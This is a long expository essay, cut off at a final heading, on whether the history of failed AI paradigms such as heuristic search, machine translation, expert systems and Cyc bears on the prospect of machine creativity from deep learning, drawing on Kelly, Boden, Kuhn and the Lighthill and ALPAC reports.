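# Failed AI paradigms and the prediction of machine creativity from deep learning

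## What is claimed about failed paradigms and machine creativity

Researchers have been trying to build thinking machines since the mid-1950s, using several different methods. In the first decades, most wrote programs that followed explicit rules. Since about 2012, the dominant method has been deep learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data. Leading researchers expected the older methods to produce general intelligence, but they did not. Some writers take this history as a warning about the narrower question of whether machines will ever be creative.

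*A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), an essay by the Harvard philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly, argues that the highest human creative achievement will not yield to AI. Kelly argues against the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expect machines to overtake people in virtually every domain. In one paragraph, he limits his claim mainly to deep learning "as well as its computational successors". He says that earlier paradigms "have already failed to realize their promise". Others may come, he says, but to suppose that some future AI "whose features we cannot meaningfully describe" will do wonders "is mythmaking, not reasoned argument about the possibilities of technology".

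### Three inferences

A reader can take three separate inferences from that paragraph, and can accept any one of them without the others:

- Earlier paradigms failed, so deep learning probably will too.
- Deep learning's successes so far do not show that it will reach creativity.
- Nothing reasonable can be said about paradigms that nobody has invented yet.

Kelly's essay mentions the failures of earlier paradigms but does not quite predict from them that deep learning will fail too. The strength of such a prediction depends on how many earlier paradigms there were, how closely they resemble deep learning, and what stopped them. A single failure caused by an obstacle that deep learning also faces is much stronger evidence than ten caused by obstacles peculiar to the earlier paradigms. Assessing the prediction therefore requires looking at the history of each case.

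Someone can say that success so far does not establish future creativity and still expect creative machines next year. The strength of the evidence from past success depends on how closely the tasks that machines have mastered resemble the goal. Kelly uses the board game Go as an example. A Go strategy is good if it wins, and nobody disputes what winning is, so mastery of Go is weak evidence about music or philosophy, where people do dispute what is good. Some of the people who built deep learning also doubt simple extrapolation. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Geoffrey Hinton stressed that neural networks improve automatically with more data and faster computers, while Yann LeCun answered that scaling current methods would not be enough: "We need new paradigms." Measured trends and controlled tests bear on this disagreement, but the works that AI systems have produced bear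 on it most directly, because a creative work would be evidence of creativity without any extrapolation from other tasks.

The charge of mythmaking is about what can be argued about methods that do not yet exist. The record of past predictions is relevant because it shows how well people have foreseen such methods before. So is any general fact that would hold whatever the new method turned out to be. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden uses one in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, a chapter from a 2004 book. Boden argues that a machine that links ideas as subtly as people do is possible in principle, because the human brain does not do it by magic, but then warns readers not to expect one soon. Kelly also relies on a general fact, ruling out the "computational successors" of deep learning, which nobody has described, on the ground that all of them would run algorithms. Whether or not Kelly's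 argument is good, it is about machines not yet invented, so a rule against such arguments would apply to doubters too.

### What a paradigm is

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, made the word "paradigm" famous in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he used it in two senses. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an admired solution to a problem, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions, which other scientists take as their model. It suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and it sets the standard for judging the answers. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares: theories, instruments, values, and metaphysics. Scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles inside the paradigm, and they ignore or explain away results that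 do not fit. When enough troublesome results accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and may adopt a rival.

Kuhn wrote about paradigms in the natural sciences, and writers on AI use the term more loosely. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* uses it "in a generic sense" for the theories and methods that a community accepts as its guide. In AI, a paradigm is a shared approach to building intelligent machines, with its own methods, standard problems and idea of what intelligence is.

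Changing standards of success make it harder to call a past paradigm a failure. Cristianini argues in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* that a field's success stories convey its paradigm, and that when the stories change, so do the goals and expectations. Expert systems are programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. When they were at their most popular, a program counted as intelligent if it performed like an expert. Some programs met that standard in narrow fields, so people who now call the approach a failure are partly applying a later standard.

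Nor do writers agree on how many paradigms there have been:

- Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, found "a single paradigm" or at most two, too few for any pattern to emerge. Allen Newell was one of the founders of the field.
- Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, also count two, one inspired by logic and one by the brain.
- A 1996 textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark had three main approaches, according to a history in Communications of the ACM. The extra one was artificial life, which later fizzled.
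- *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* has four: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence", meaning systems such as ChatGPT. It leaves out the game-playing programs of the 1950s and 1960s.

In the last of these lists, deep learning is a paradigm that a newer one has overtaken, although ChatGPT runs on a deep neural network. With any of the lists, a generalisation about failed paradigms rests on only a few cases.

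Kuhn thought that a scientific revolution loses some of the old explanations but increases the number and importance of the puzzles a science can solve. If he is right, successful sciences also have discarded paradigms in their past, so we can't tell from discarded paradigms alone whether the current one will be discarded too.

### Rules written by people, strengths learned from data

In symbolic AI, people write the rules a program follows. Symbols stand for things or ideas, and the program manipulates them through explicit steps of inference. For example, a medical program might have a rule linking an excess of the pigment bilirubin to unusual pallor. When a doctor enters "high pallor" for a patient, the program's inference engine finds the matching rule and suggests excess bilirubin as a possible cause. Someone has to get each rule from a specialist and type it in, and people can read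 the program's knowledge line by line.

In deep learning nobody writes such rules. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. Numbers representing the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, enter the network. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the connection strengths, and passes on a result. At the start of training the strengths are arbitrary and the output is useless. The loss measures how wrong the output is. The training procedure adjusts each strength slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

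"Deep" means that the units are arranged in many layers. In a network trained on images, early layers may come to respond to lines and curves, and later ones to combinations of these, such as windows or street signs. Language models learn in a similar way by predicting missing or upcoming words in huge amounts of text. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Tuesday and Thursday, whose lists are nearly alike, so what the network learns about one day also applies to the other without anyone writing a rule. Learning this way makes it very hard for people to read what the network has learned.

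Symbolic AI depended on people who could state what they knew. Deep learning largely removes that dependence, so at least one old obstacle does not carry over when past failures are used to forecast its future. Deep learning also descends from a rival of symbolic AI that existed long before symbolic AI failed. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus date both visions, manipulating symbols and modelling the brain, to the early 1950s.

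Symbolic AI and deep learning are both programs running on computers, and Kelly uses "paradigm" in a narrow sense that separates them and a broad sense that includes both. In the paragraph on failure, they must be different paradigms, or there would be no earlier ones to fail. By the end of the essay, the paradigm is "computationalist" and deep learning is just one form of it. In this broad sense, everything AI has tried belongs to a single paradigm, and the argument is no longer about a succession of failures.

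### What creativity means

Psychologists commonly use what they call the standard definition, which says that a creative product is both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters can be new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) adds that the product need only be new to its maker. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton did not know of Leibniz's work. Boden calls this psychological creativity and uses "historical creativity" for ideas nobody has had before. The distinction is hard to apply to a program trained on much of the world's text, since an idea that is new to the user may have been in the training data.

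Boden also requires surprise, and sorts creativity into three kinds according to where the surprise comes from.

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds new and valuable things within existing rules or styles. Dickens piled seven adjectives onto Scrooge, "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", which English grammar had always allowed.
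- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules or standards of a field, so that things become possible that were not before. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key.

Kelly also writes about Schoenberg, but argues that creativity requires more than new rules. Kelly concedes that an algorithm that rewrites its own rules of composition could easily produce music as alien to us as Schoenberg's was to Vienna in 1913. Kelly considers Schoenberg creative because his work changed what people understood music to be, because listeners could find in it a vision of what the world should be, and because a community came to accept it, though such acceptance may take generations.

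Boden and Kelly agree more than one might expect about what programs can do. By 2004 Boden already credited "a few" programs with transforming their own conceptual spaces, the styles of thought they worked in. Some made random changes to their own rules and bred from the best results. Making these changes was easier than stating aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to judge the results itself, and in the image-making programs a person still chose the best ones. So the same program can be transformationally creative by Boden's definition and far from creative by Kelly's.

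"AI will be creative" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another, and some disputes about it are over what counts as the rules of a field. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo as exploratory, because the rules of Go stayed the same. Yet Kelly grants that there is a strong case that AlphaGo and its variants found a whole new way of playing. The case for calling the move transformational is much stronger if the relevant rules are the habits expert players had learned rather than the rulebook.

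Opinions on language models are similarly mixed. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) held that these models could "at most" combine and explore because they learn from a given body of text, and that the training methods of the time could not produce transformation. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns all three of Boden's kinds of creativity into search procedures for language models. It defines the transformational kind as changing the rules or assumptions that decide which solutions are admissible, a much easier standard to meet than Schoenberg's. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that this vocabulary has become a comfort to academics, who can classify AI's output as "sophisticated search" and therefore as "not really creative".

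Other writers emphasize how the work came about. The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that if you knock over some paint and it happens to make a beautiful picture, you have not been creative, because you did not intend it. Runco (2023), in *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity to Account for the Artificial Creativity of AI*, would add authenticity and intentionality to the definition, so AI would have only "artificial creativity" however good its output is. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, want to drop the requirement of conscious intention. In their view, calling someone creative means crediting them with an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things, and intention is only one sign of that ability.

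Kelly's standard combines two conditions, and evidence about what AI can do tests only the first. The first is that a community changes its standards because of the machine's work, which can be observed. The second is that the work can count as the expression of a vision for human good. Kelly holds that nothing we know to be the result of an algorithm can meet this second condition, so no output, however impressive, could overturn that answer. The essay allows that a machine that settled an important open problem might pass for a creative mathematician, though not for a Schoenberg. AI systems settled such problems in 2026.

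### What it means for a paradigm to fail

"Failed", like "creative", is a loose word. Sometimes it means only that a paradigm did not succeed by the predicted date. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT professor Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. His forecast was wrong, but the method may have needed only more time or a faster computer.

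A paradigm can also stall permanently, so that further work brings it no closer to the goal. The best candidate is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. By 2017 it held 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, but a 2021 IEEE Spectrum article still judged it nowhere near general intelligence. It is hard to tell a permanent stall from a long pause. According to the same article, both symbolic AI and neural networks seemed to have failed by the 1990s, yet neural networks later became deep learning.

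Other paradigms were useful but fell short of their aim. Expert systems were useful in mineral prospecting, tax planning and computer configuration, but they did not achieve the broad intelligence that Newell and Herbert Simon expected from a program with enough facts and premises. Deep learning could fail in this sense and still produce a lot of exploratory work that people value.

Of the three, a permanent stall gives the most support to a forecast that deep learning will fail, but only if the cause of the stall also applies to deep learning. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the old paradigms promised. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, conjectured that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning "or any other feature of intelligence". Boden regards creativity as an aspect of ordinary intelligence, grounded in perception,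 memory and conceptual thinking. On that view, a shortfall in intelligence is some evidence of a shortfall in creativity, and progress in either is some evidence of progress in the other. Kelly holds that radical creativity differs in kind from everyday creativity and that no algorithm can have it. If so, symbolic AI could not have been radically creative even if it had achieved everything its founders promised, and its failure adds nothing to the case against deep learning.

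## Search programs and expert systems, 1956 to the early 1990s

Symbolic AI raised great hopes twice. From 1956 to the early 1970s, researchers placed their hopes mostly in heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to look for a solution among many possible steps. From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, researchers and their funders placed their hopes in expert systems. Neither approach produced a general thinking machine, but the two stopped for different reasons, and only some of those reasons could also stop deep learning.

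### How heuristic search worked

In heuristic search, a programmer specifies a starting point, a goal and the permitted steps, and the program looks for a sequence of steps from the start to the goal. There are usually far too many sequences to try, so the programmer adds heuristics, or rules of thumb about which steps to try first and which to skip.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote Logic Theorist, the first well-known program of this kind, in 1955 and 1956. It looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Their paper *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) explains that it worked backwards from the expression it had to prove. It first looked for a known theorem that would turn into that expression after a substitution of variables. If it found none, it looked for a theorem that some statement A implied the expression, and then tried to prove A. If that also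 failed and the expression had the form "p implies r", it looked for a known theorem "p implies q" and then tried to prove "q implies r".

One example is the program's proof of "p implies p". Substitution failed because the program's memory held no similar theorem. The next method required proving p on its own, which is impossible in general, since p may be false. Chaining succeeded because the program already had the theorem "p implies (p or p)" and needed only "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom.

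Rules of thumb kept the search short. Before attempting substitutions, the program computed a rough description of each theorem on its list, including the number of different variables, and tried only those whose description matched that of the theorem to be proved. This left about a tenth of the list. Newell and his co-authors estimated that their main exhaustive search method would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

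Logic Theorist could do only logic. The same three men began the General Problem Solver in 1957 to separate the method of search from the subject matter. A user described a problem to it as a set of objects, a goal and some operators, which are permitted ways of changing one object into another. The user also supplied a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference between objects. The program then repeatedly compared the present object with the goal, picked a difference, chose an operator from the table to reduce it, and applied that operator. If the operator did not fit the object, the program first set a subgoal of changing the object until it did.

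To turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", the program first applies an operator that swaps the two sides of the "and", because R is on the wrong side. The left part now contains "implies" where the goal has "or", so the program uses a rule of logic to turn "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Another swap puts Q first. The cycle is not specific to logic, and the program also solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river, once somebody had written out the operators and differences for each.

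### The theorems and the predictions of 1957

Newell and colleagues tested Logic Theorist on the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of them and stored each one for use in later proofs. About half of the proofs took less than a minute on a computer that performed about 15,000 operations a second.

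The program's success depended heavily on which theorems it had in memory. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems, but found no proof with only the axioms. When the experimenters gave it the axioms and one useful theorem as a hint, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. The time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step. Extra theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory but only about 15 with the axioms and a single theorem, because the larger memory led the program to try so many approaches that failed.

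Simon and Newell were nonetheless very confident. On November 14, 1957, Simon gave a talk they had prepared together to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, which the society's journal published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. There were now machines, Simon said, "that think, that learn, and that create". The blog Conversable Economist reproduces the four predictions they made for the following ten years, two of them about creative work:

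- A computer would be the world's chess champion. This took forty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It did so by heuristic search on special hardware, examining about 200 million positions a second.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None had done so by 1967. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the proof themselves. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. One can argue about how important that theorem was. There is no such doubt about the open problems that AI systems settled in 2026, using deep learning.
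- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It is impossible to date this one, since Simon and Newell did not say which critics or how many. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon reported that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. Critics had reached no such general verdict by 1967, and they were still arguing in the 1990s about David Cope's computer imitations of Bach.
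- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Many psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information, but most psychological theories never took this form.

None of the four predictions came true by its date. Heuristic search eventually fulfilled the chess prediction, so Simon and Newell were wrong about the time and computing power needed rather than the method. The theorem prediction came true most clearly through a method they were not using.

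The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the talk in a letter to the same journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. He offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The joke has a serious point, since an optimist whose machine has not arrived can always ask for more time, while a single success refutes someone who said it never would.

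Chess had seemed especially important to the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who expected to find the core of human intellectual behaviour in great chess playing, as Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes their recollection in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov but do almost nothing else. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this kind of mistaken expectation the first-step fallacy, a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

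### The combinatorial explosion

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. That makes about 35 × 35 possible sequences for the next two turns, and each further turn multiplies the total by about 35.

| Moves ahead | Possible lines of play |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 |
| 8 | 2,251,875,390,625 |

Some of these lines lead to the same position, but that slows the growth only a little. Even if the computer that ran Logic Theorist could have processed each line in a single operation, looking eight moves ahead would have taken it nearly five years. In general, with n alternatives at each of r steps, there are n to the power r paths. AI researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware alone helps little, because a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead.

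Heuristics reduce the number of paths. In one common technique, alpha-beta pruning, the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it already has. In the best case, this cuts the 2.25 trillion lines to about 3 million and lets the program look about twice as far ahead for the same effort, but the number of lines still grows exponentially as the program looks further ahead.

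Chess is also an easy case, because its rules fix the list of legal moves. A program that plans a journey or reads a newspaper has no such list, and each fact it learns may combine with all the others. Logic Theorist ran into a small version of this problem when it spent 45 minutes on theorem 2.48.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The most expensive early disappointment was in translation. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. Over the next decade, translation programs looked words up in a dictionary and rearranged them using grammatical rules. Their methods differed from those of Logic Theorist, but they too depended on people to write down the necessary knowledge.

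The US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for much of this work on machine translation, and in 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences form a committee, known as ALPAC, to assess it. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics texts worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations and had 29 percent lower comprehension.

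ALPAC printed four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The second error arose because the Russian word for cell also means cage, and the word for tissue also means fabric. To choose the right meanings, a translator has to know that the article is about biology and what biologists do. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, had written that the work had run into a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand the text.

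The committee based its verdict partly on economics. It found that the supply of translators exceeded demand, and suggested that some scientists would do better to learn Russian. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the translations were poor but finds parts of the report unfair. The committee had compared general-purpose systems with the 1954 demonstration, which its makers had built for a handful of sentences, and had not mentioned that two of the four programs were still experimental prototypes. It also put government spending at $20 million, though American research on machine translation probably received closer to $12 or $13 million. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, even though it had recommended supporting basic research on computers and language. A few translation projects continued into the 1970s.

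ALPAC was right about the near future, but Yngve had correctly told the committee that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible. Neural networks now routinely translate scientific articles. The lack of useful translation in 1966 was therefore good evidence against writing grammar and dictionary rules by hand, but poor evidence about whether any machine would ever translate well.

### The Lighthill report and its critics

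In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review AI as an outsider. He wrote the review in 1972, after about two months of reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which he called building robots. The bridge also included programs for chess and general problem solving. He approved of automation and the models, though both had disappointed him. He saw little justification for the bridge.

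Lighthill thought one general cause of the disappointments was a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Programs did well only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about a particular problem, and general problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club. Lighthill mainly credited even that to the people who had written the formula the programs used to judge positions. He greatly admired Terry Winograd's program, which could converse in English about coloured blocks on a table. But a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation, and a wider range of topics would lead to a combinatorial explosion again.

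The council printed several replies alongside the report:

- Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with an aim of its own, to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour. Researchers had known about the explosion for years, and heuristics were their response to it. Nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. But Sutherland also conceded that there was no solution in sight to the problem of making a program create its own heuristics.
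- Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions. In Michie's view, experimental robots were test equipment for theories of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics.
- Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, accepted most of the criticism of AI as technology. Its real value, he thought, was in giving psychology theories precise enough to run on a computer.

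John McCarthy of Stanford, who had helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, replied to Lighthill separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing the combinatorial explosion, so researchers could hardly have overlooked the problem. He also corrected Lighthill on chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually went wrong by failing to examine a line of play rather than by misjudging the final position.

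McCarthy also complained that too many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked. Occasionally someone devised a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once it had the relevant facts. The General Problem Solver was one, and its inventors' belief in it had led to published predictions. McCarthy wrote that the goals might have been achieved "if the inventors of the formalisms had been right about them". He bet £250 that chess programs would play better than amateurs by 1978, and he lost.

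The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, finds that Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked, because the research council had steered him at the outset. Agar traces the report's argument to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Evidence beyond the council's record also suggests that the critics had their own case to defend. In a survey of British computing in the 1960s, Michie had drawn almost the same map of the field as Lighthill's, with a question mark on the bridge.

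Lighthill's forecasts were partly right. He reported that most people who had studied general-purpose learning systems with large stores of knowledge thought it unrealistic to expect them in the twentieth century, and none had appeared by its end. But he also wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", and by the 1990s neural networks were reading the amounts on bank cheques. In this case, he correctly described what the programs of 1972 could not do but treated it as a limit on machines in general.

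The report damaged confidence in AI in Britain for nearly a decade. Elsewhere the field did not shrink as the term "AI winter" suggests. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American association for AI research almost tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Many of its members were turning to a different kind of program.

### How expert systems worked

Lighthill had complained that programs succeeded only when people filled them with detailed knowledge of one subject. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford treated the same observation as a reason to collect a lot of knowledge from specialists and keep the subject narrow. Their program DENDRAL, which Lighthill praised, used many facts about how molecules break apart to work out the structure of chemical compounds from measurements.

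MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It had several hundred rules, which its developers wrote after long discussions with specialists. One rule, in ordinary English, was roughly this: if the organism is Gram-positive (a standard staining test turns it purple), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

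MYCIN worked backwards, much as Logic Theorist did. Its goal was to identify the organism, so it collected the rules that draw conclusions about identity and took them one at a time. To use the streptococcus rule it had to know the result of the stain. If no other rule could supply the result, it asked the doctor, and then it did the same for shape and growth. Suppose the doctor was certain about the stain and the chains but only 0.8 certain that the organism was round. The program took the lowest of the three figures, 0.8, and multiplied it by the strength of the rule:

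0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If a second rule, perhaps about where in the body the sample came from, supported streptococcus with a strength of 0.5, that evidence closed half of the remaining gap between 0.56 and certainty:

0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78

After weighing the possible organisms, MYCIN recommended drugs. A doctor who wondered why it had asked a question could type "why", and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. A combinatorial explosion was unlikely because only a few rules were relevant to each goal and the chains of reasoning were short.

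### What expert systems achieved and what their backers promised

MYCIN did well in a 1979 study in which eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 percent of the time. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. But MYCIN never entered routine use, partly because a consultation meant a long session of answering questions at a computer terminal.

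Expert systems did better in business. The Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in a huge number of combinations, and its staff had to make sure that each order included the right cables, cabinets and power supplies. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program to do this called R1, which the company renamed XCON. According to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, the program was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 the company had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

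Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful programs such as expert systems, and that few experts were still discussing human-level AI as a near-term prospect. Judged by what most of their builders promised, expert systems did not fail for several years.

Japan announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and started it in 1982. Over ten years, it was meant to produce computers with many processors working in parallel, which would draw logical conclusions very quickly, converse in ordinary language, translate, and interpret pictures. The Japanese government spent about ¥54 billion on it, roughly $400 million. The project alarmed other countries. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, and American companies formed a joint research organisation, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

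The Japanese researchers built working parallel computers, the largest with several hundred processors, and a logic-based programming language to run on them. But by 1992 they had nothing close to a machine that could hold a conversation. Faster inference had turned out to be of limited use without knowledge to reason from. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few buyers wanted special ones for logic, and the government offered the project's software free to anyone.

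### Where expert systems stopped

Getting that knowledge was slow. An engineer had to interview a specialist, turn the answers into rules, try them on real cases and go back to the specialist with the mistakes. Specialists often could not say how they reached a judgement, and a rule they stated confidently might have exceptions they noticed only when the program got a case wrong.

By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and Digital's staff were changing about half of them every year as new products came out. Because the rules interacted, changing one could stop others from working correctly. XCON could not learn from the orders it had processed, so people had to make each correction.

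Expert systems were also brittle. They could perform like a specialist on ordinary cases and then make absurd mistakes on a case slightly outside their subject. In 1984, McCarthy gave the example of MYCIN, which would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before then. MYCIN had no rules about patients dying during treatment and no way to detect that something was missing.

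Adding rules helps only up to a point, because almost every rule about the real world has an endless list of exceptions. Turning the key starts a car only if the battery is charged, there is petrol in the tank, no potato is blocking the exhaust pipe, and so on. Researchers call this the qualification problem. People handle these exceptions with common sense, which specialists don't think to mention in interviews.

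The market for expert systems declined before anyone had settled these questions. Many companies ran their systems on expensive computers designed for LISP, the main programming language of AI. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose workstations matched their performance. Hardware prices caused that collapse, so it is not evidence about the rules in expert systems. But the industry also had problems beyond hardware. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of July 1990 about slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry. By the early 1990s, companies were finding even the successful systems too expensive to maintain.

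### Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat, who had earlier written programs meant to make discoveries, started Cyc in 1984 because he thought that more knowledge, of a different kind, would cure brittleness. At the new Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas, his team set out to write down the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that people cannot be in two places at once. Lenat expected that after about ten years the program would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

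The work on Cyc showed that the gaps in a program's knowledge can be strange. In one well-known episode, Cyc's knowledge base contained the fact that people have no electrical parts and a description of a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. The program treated the razor as part of "Fred while shaving" and output a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Someone then had to identify the missing assumption and add it.

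Cyc became a separate company in the 1990s and relied on government and commercial contracts. Writing its rules took well over a thousand person-years. Customers used it for some specialised tasks, but it never made the hoped-for change from relying on hand-written rules to learning mainly by reading on its own. Cyc is more informative than most abandoned projects because it had more than thirty years to make that change. Funders cut off machine translation and many expert systems after about a decade, so defenders can say that the work needed more time.

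### What remained in ordinary software

Much of the work survived under other names. To write their AI programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon invented list processing, a flexible way of storing data whose size is not known in advance. It became a standard part of programming. According to McCarthy, other languages borrowed conditional expressions and functions that call themselves from LISP, and the first proposals for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, were motivated by AI. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie wrote that programmers had adopted some of AI's search techniques without knowing where they came from.

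Search methods from the 1960s still find routes on maps and guide characters through video games. Companies use if-then rules to check insurance claims and calculate taxes. Even one of the translation programs that ALPAC held up as inadequate was, according to Hutchins, a forerunner of Systran, which the European Commission later used for decades. People seldom call any of this AI, so a list of AI's paradigms makes the older ones look less productive than they were.

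### From two histories to a forecast

A detailed history makes it possible to identify the obstacle that stopped one method and ask whether it would stop another. The combinatorial explosion is a property of problems, so deep learning has not removed it. There are still far too many possible proofs or melodies to try them all. However, the source of the heuristics has changed. Logic Theorist, the chess programs and MYCIN all got theirs from people, and in 1972 Sutherland could see no way for a program to create its own. AlphaGo used millions of positions to learn which moves were worth examining and who was likely to win. The work of writing rules by hand, which hampered XCON and Cyc, is even less of an obstacle for deep learning.

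The problem of brittleness applies better to deep learning. Neural networks can also fail in odd ways on inputs unlike their training data, and a program meant to break the rules of an art form would, almost by definition, depart from what it had learned. Small demonstrations are another hazard, whatever the method. The chairman of ALPAC warned that miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive", and a test of creativity that covers only a few short tasks could be deceptive in the same way.

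It is much harder to estimate a rate of failure from these histories. Heuristic search and expert systems are in the record because they were famous and then disappointed people, so they are not a random sample of the approaches researchers have tried. The verdicts also depend on when they are made. Heuristic search had failed to produce a chess champion by 1973 but succeeded in 1997. An estimate would require a list of approaches chosen without regard to their outcomes, a fixed standard of success, and a fixed period in which to meet it.

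## Early programs built to discover, compose and paint

Logic Theorist, the chess programs and XCON worked on problems that people had set. From the 1970s, some researchers and artists wrote programs meant to come up with mathematical concepts, scientific laws, pictures or music. These programs are the closest historical precedent for a creative machine, because their authors were aiming at creativity. How much they prove depends on how much of each result came from the program, and how much the author put in beforehand or picked out afterwards.

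### AM

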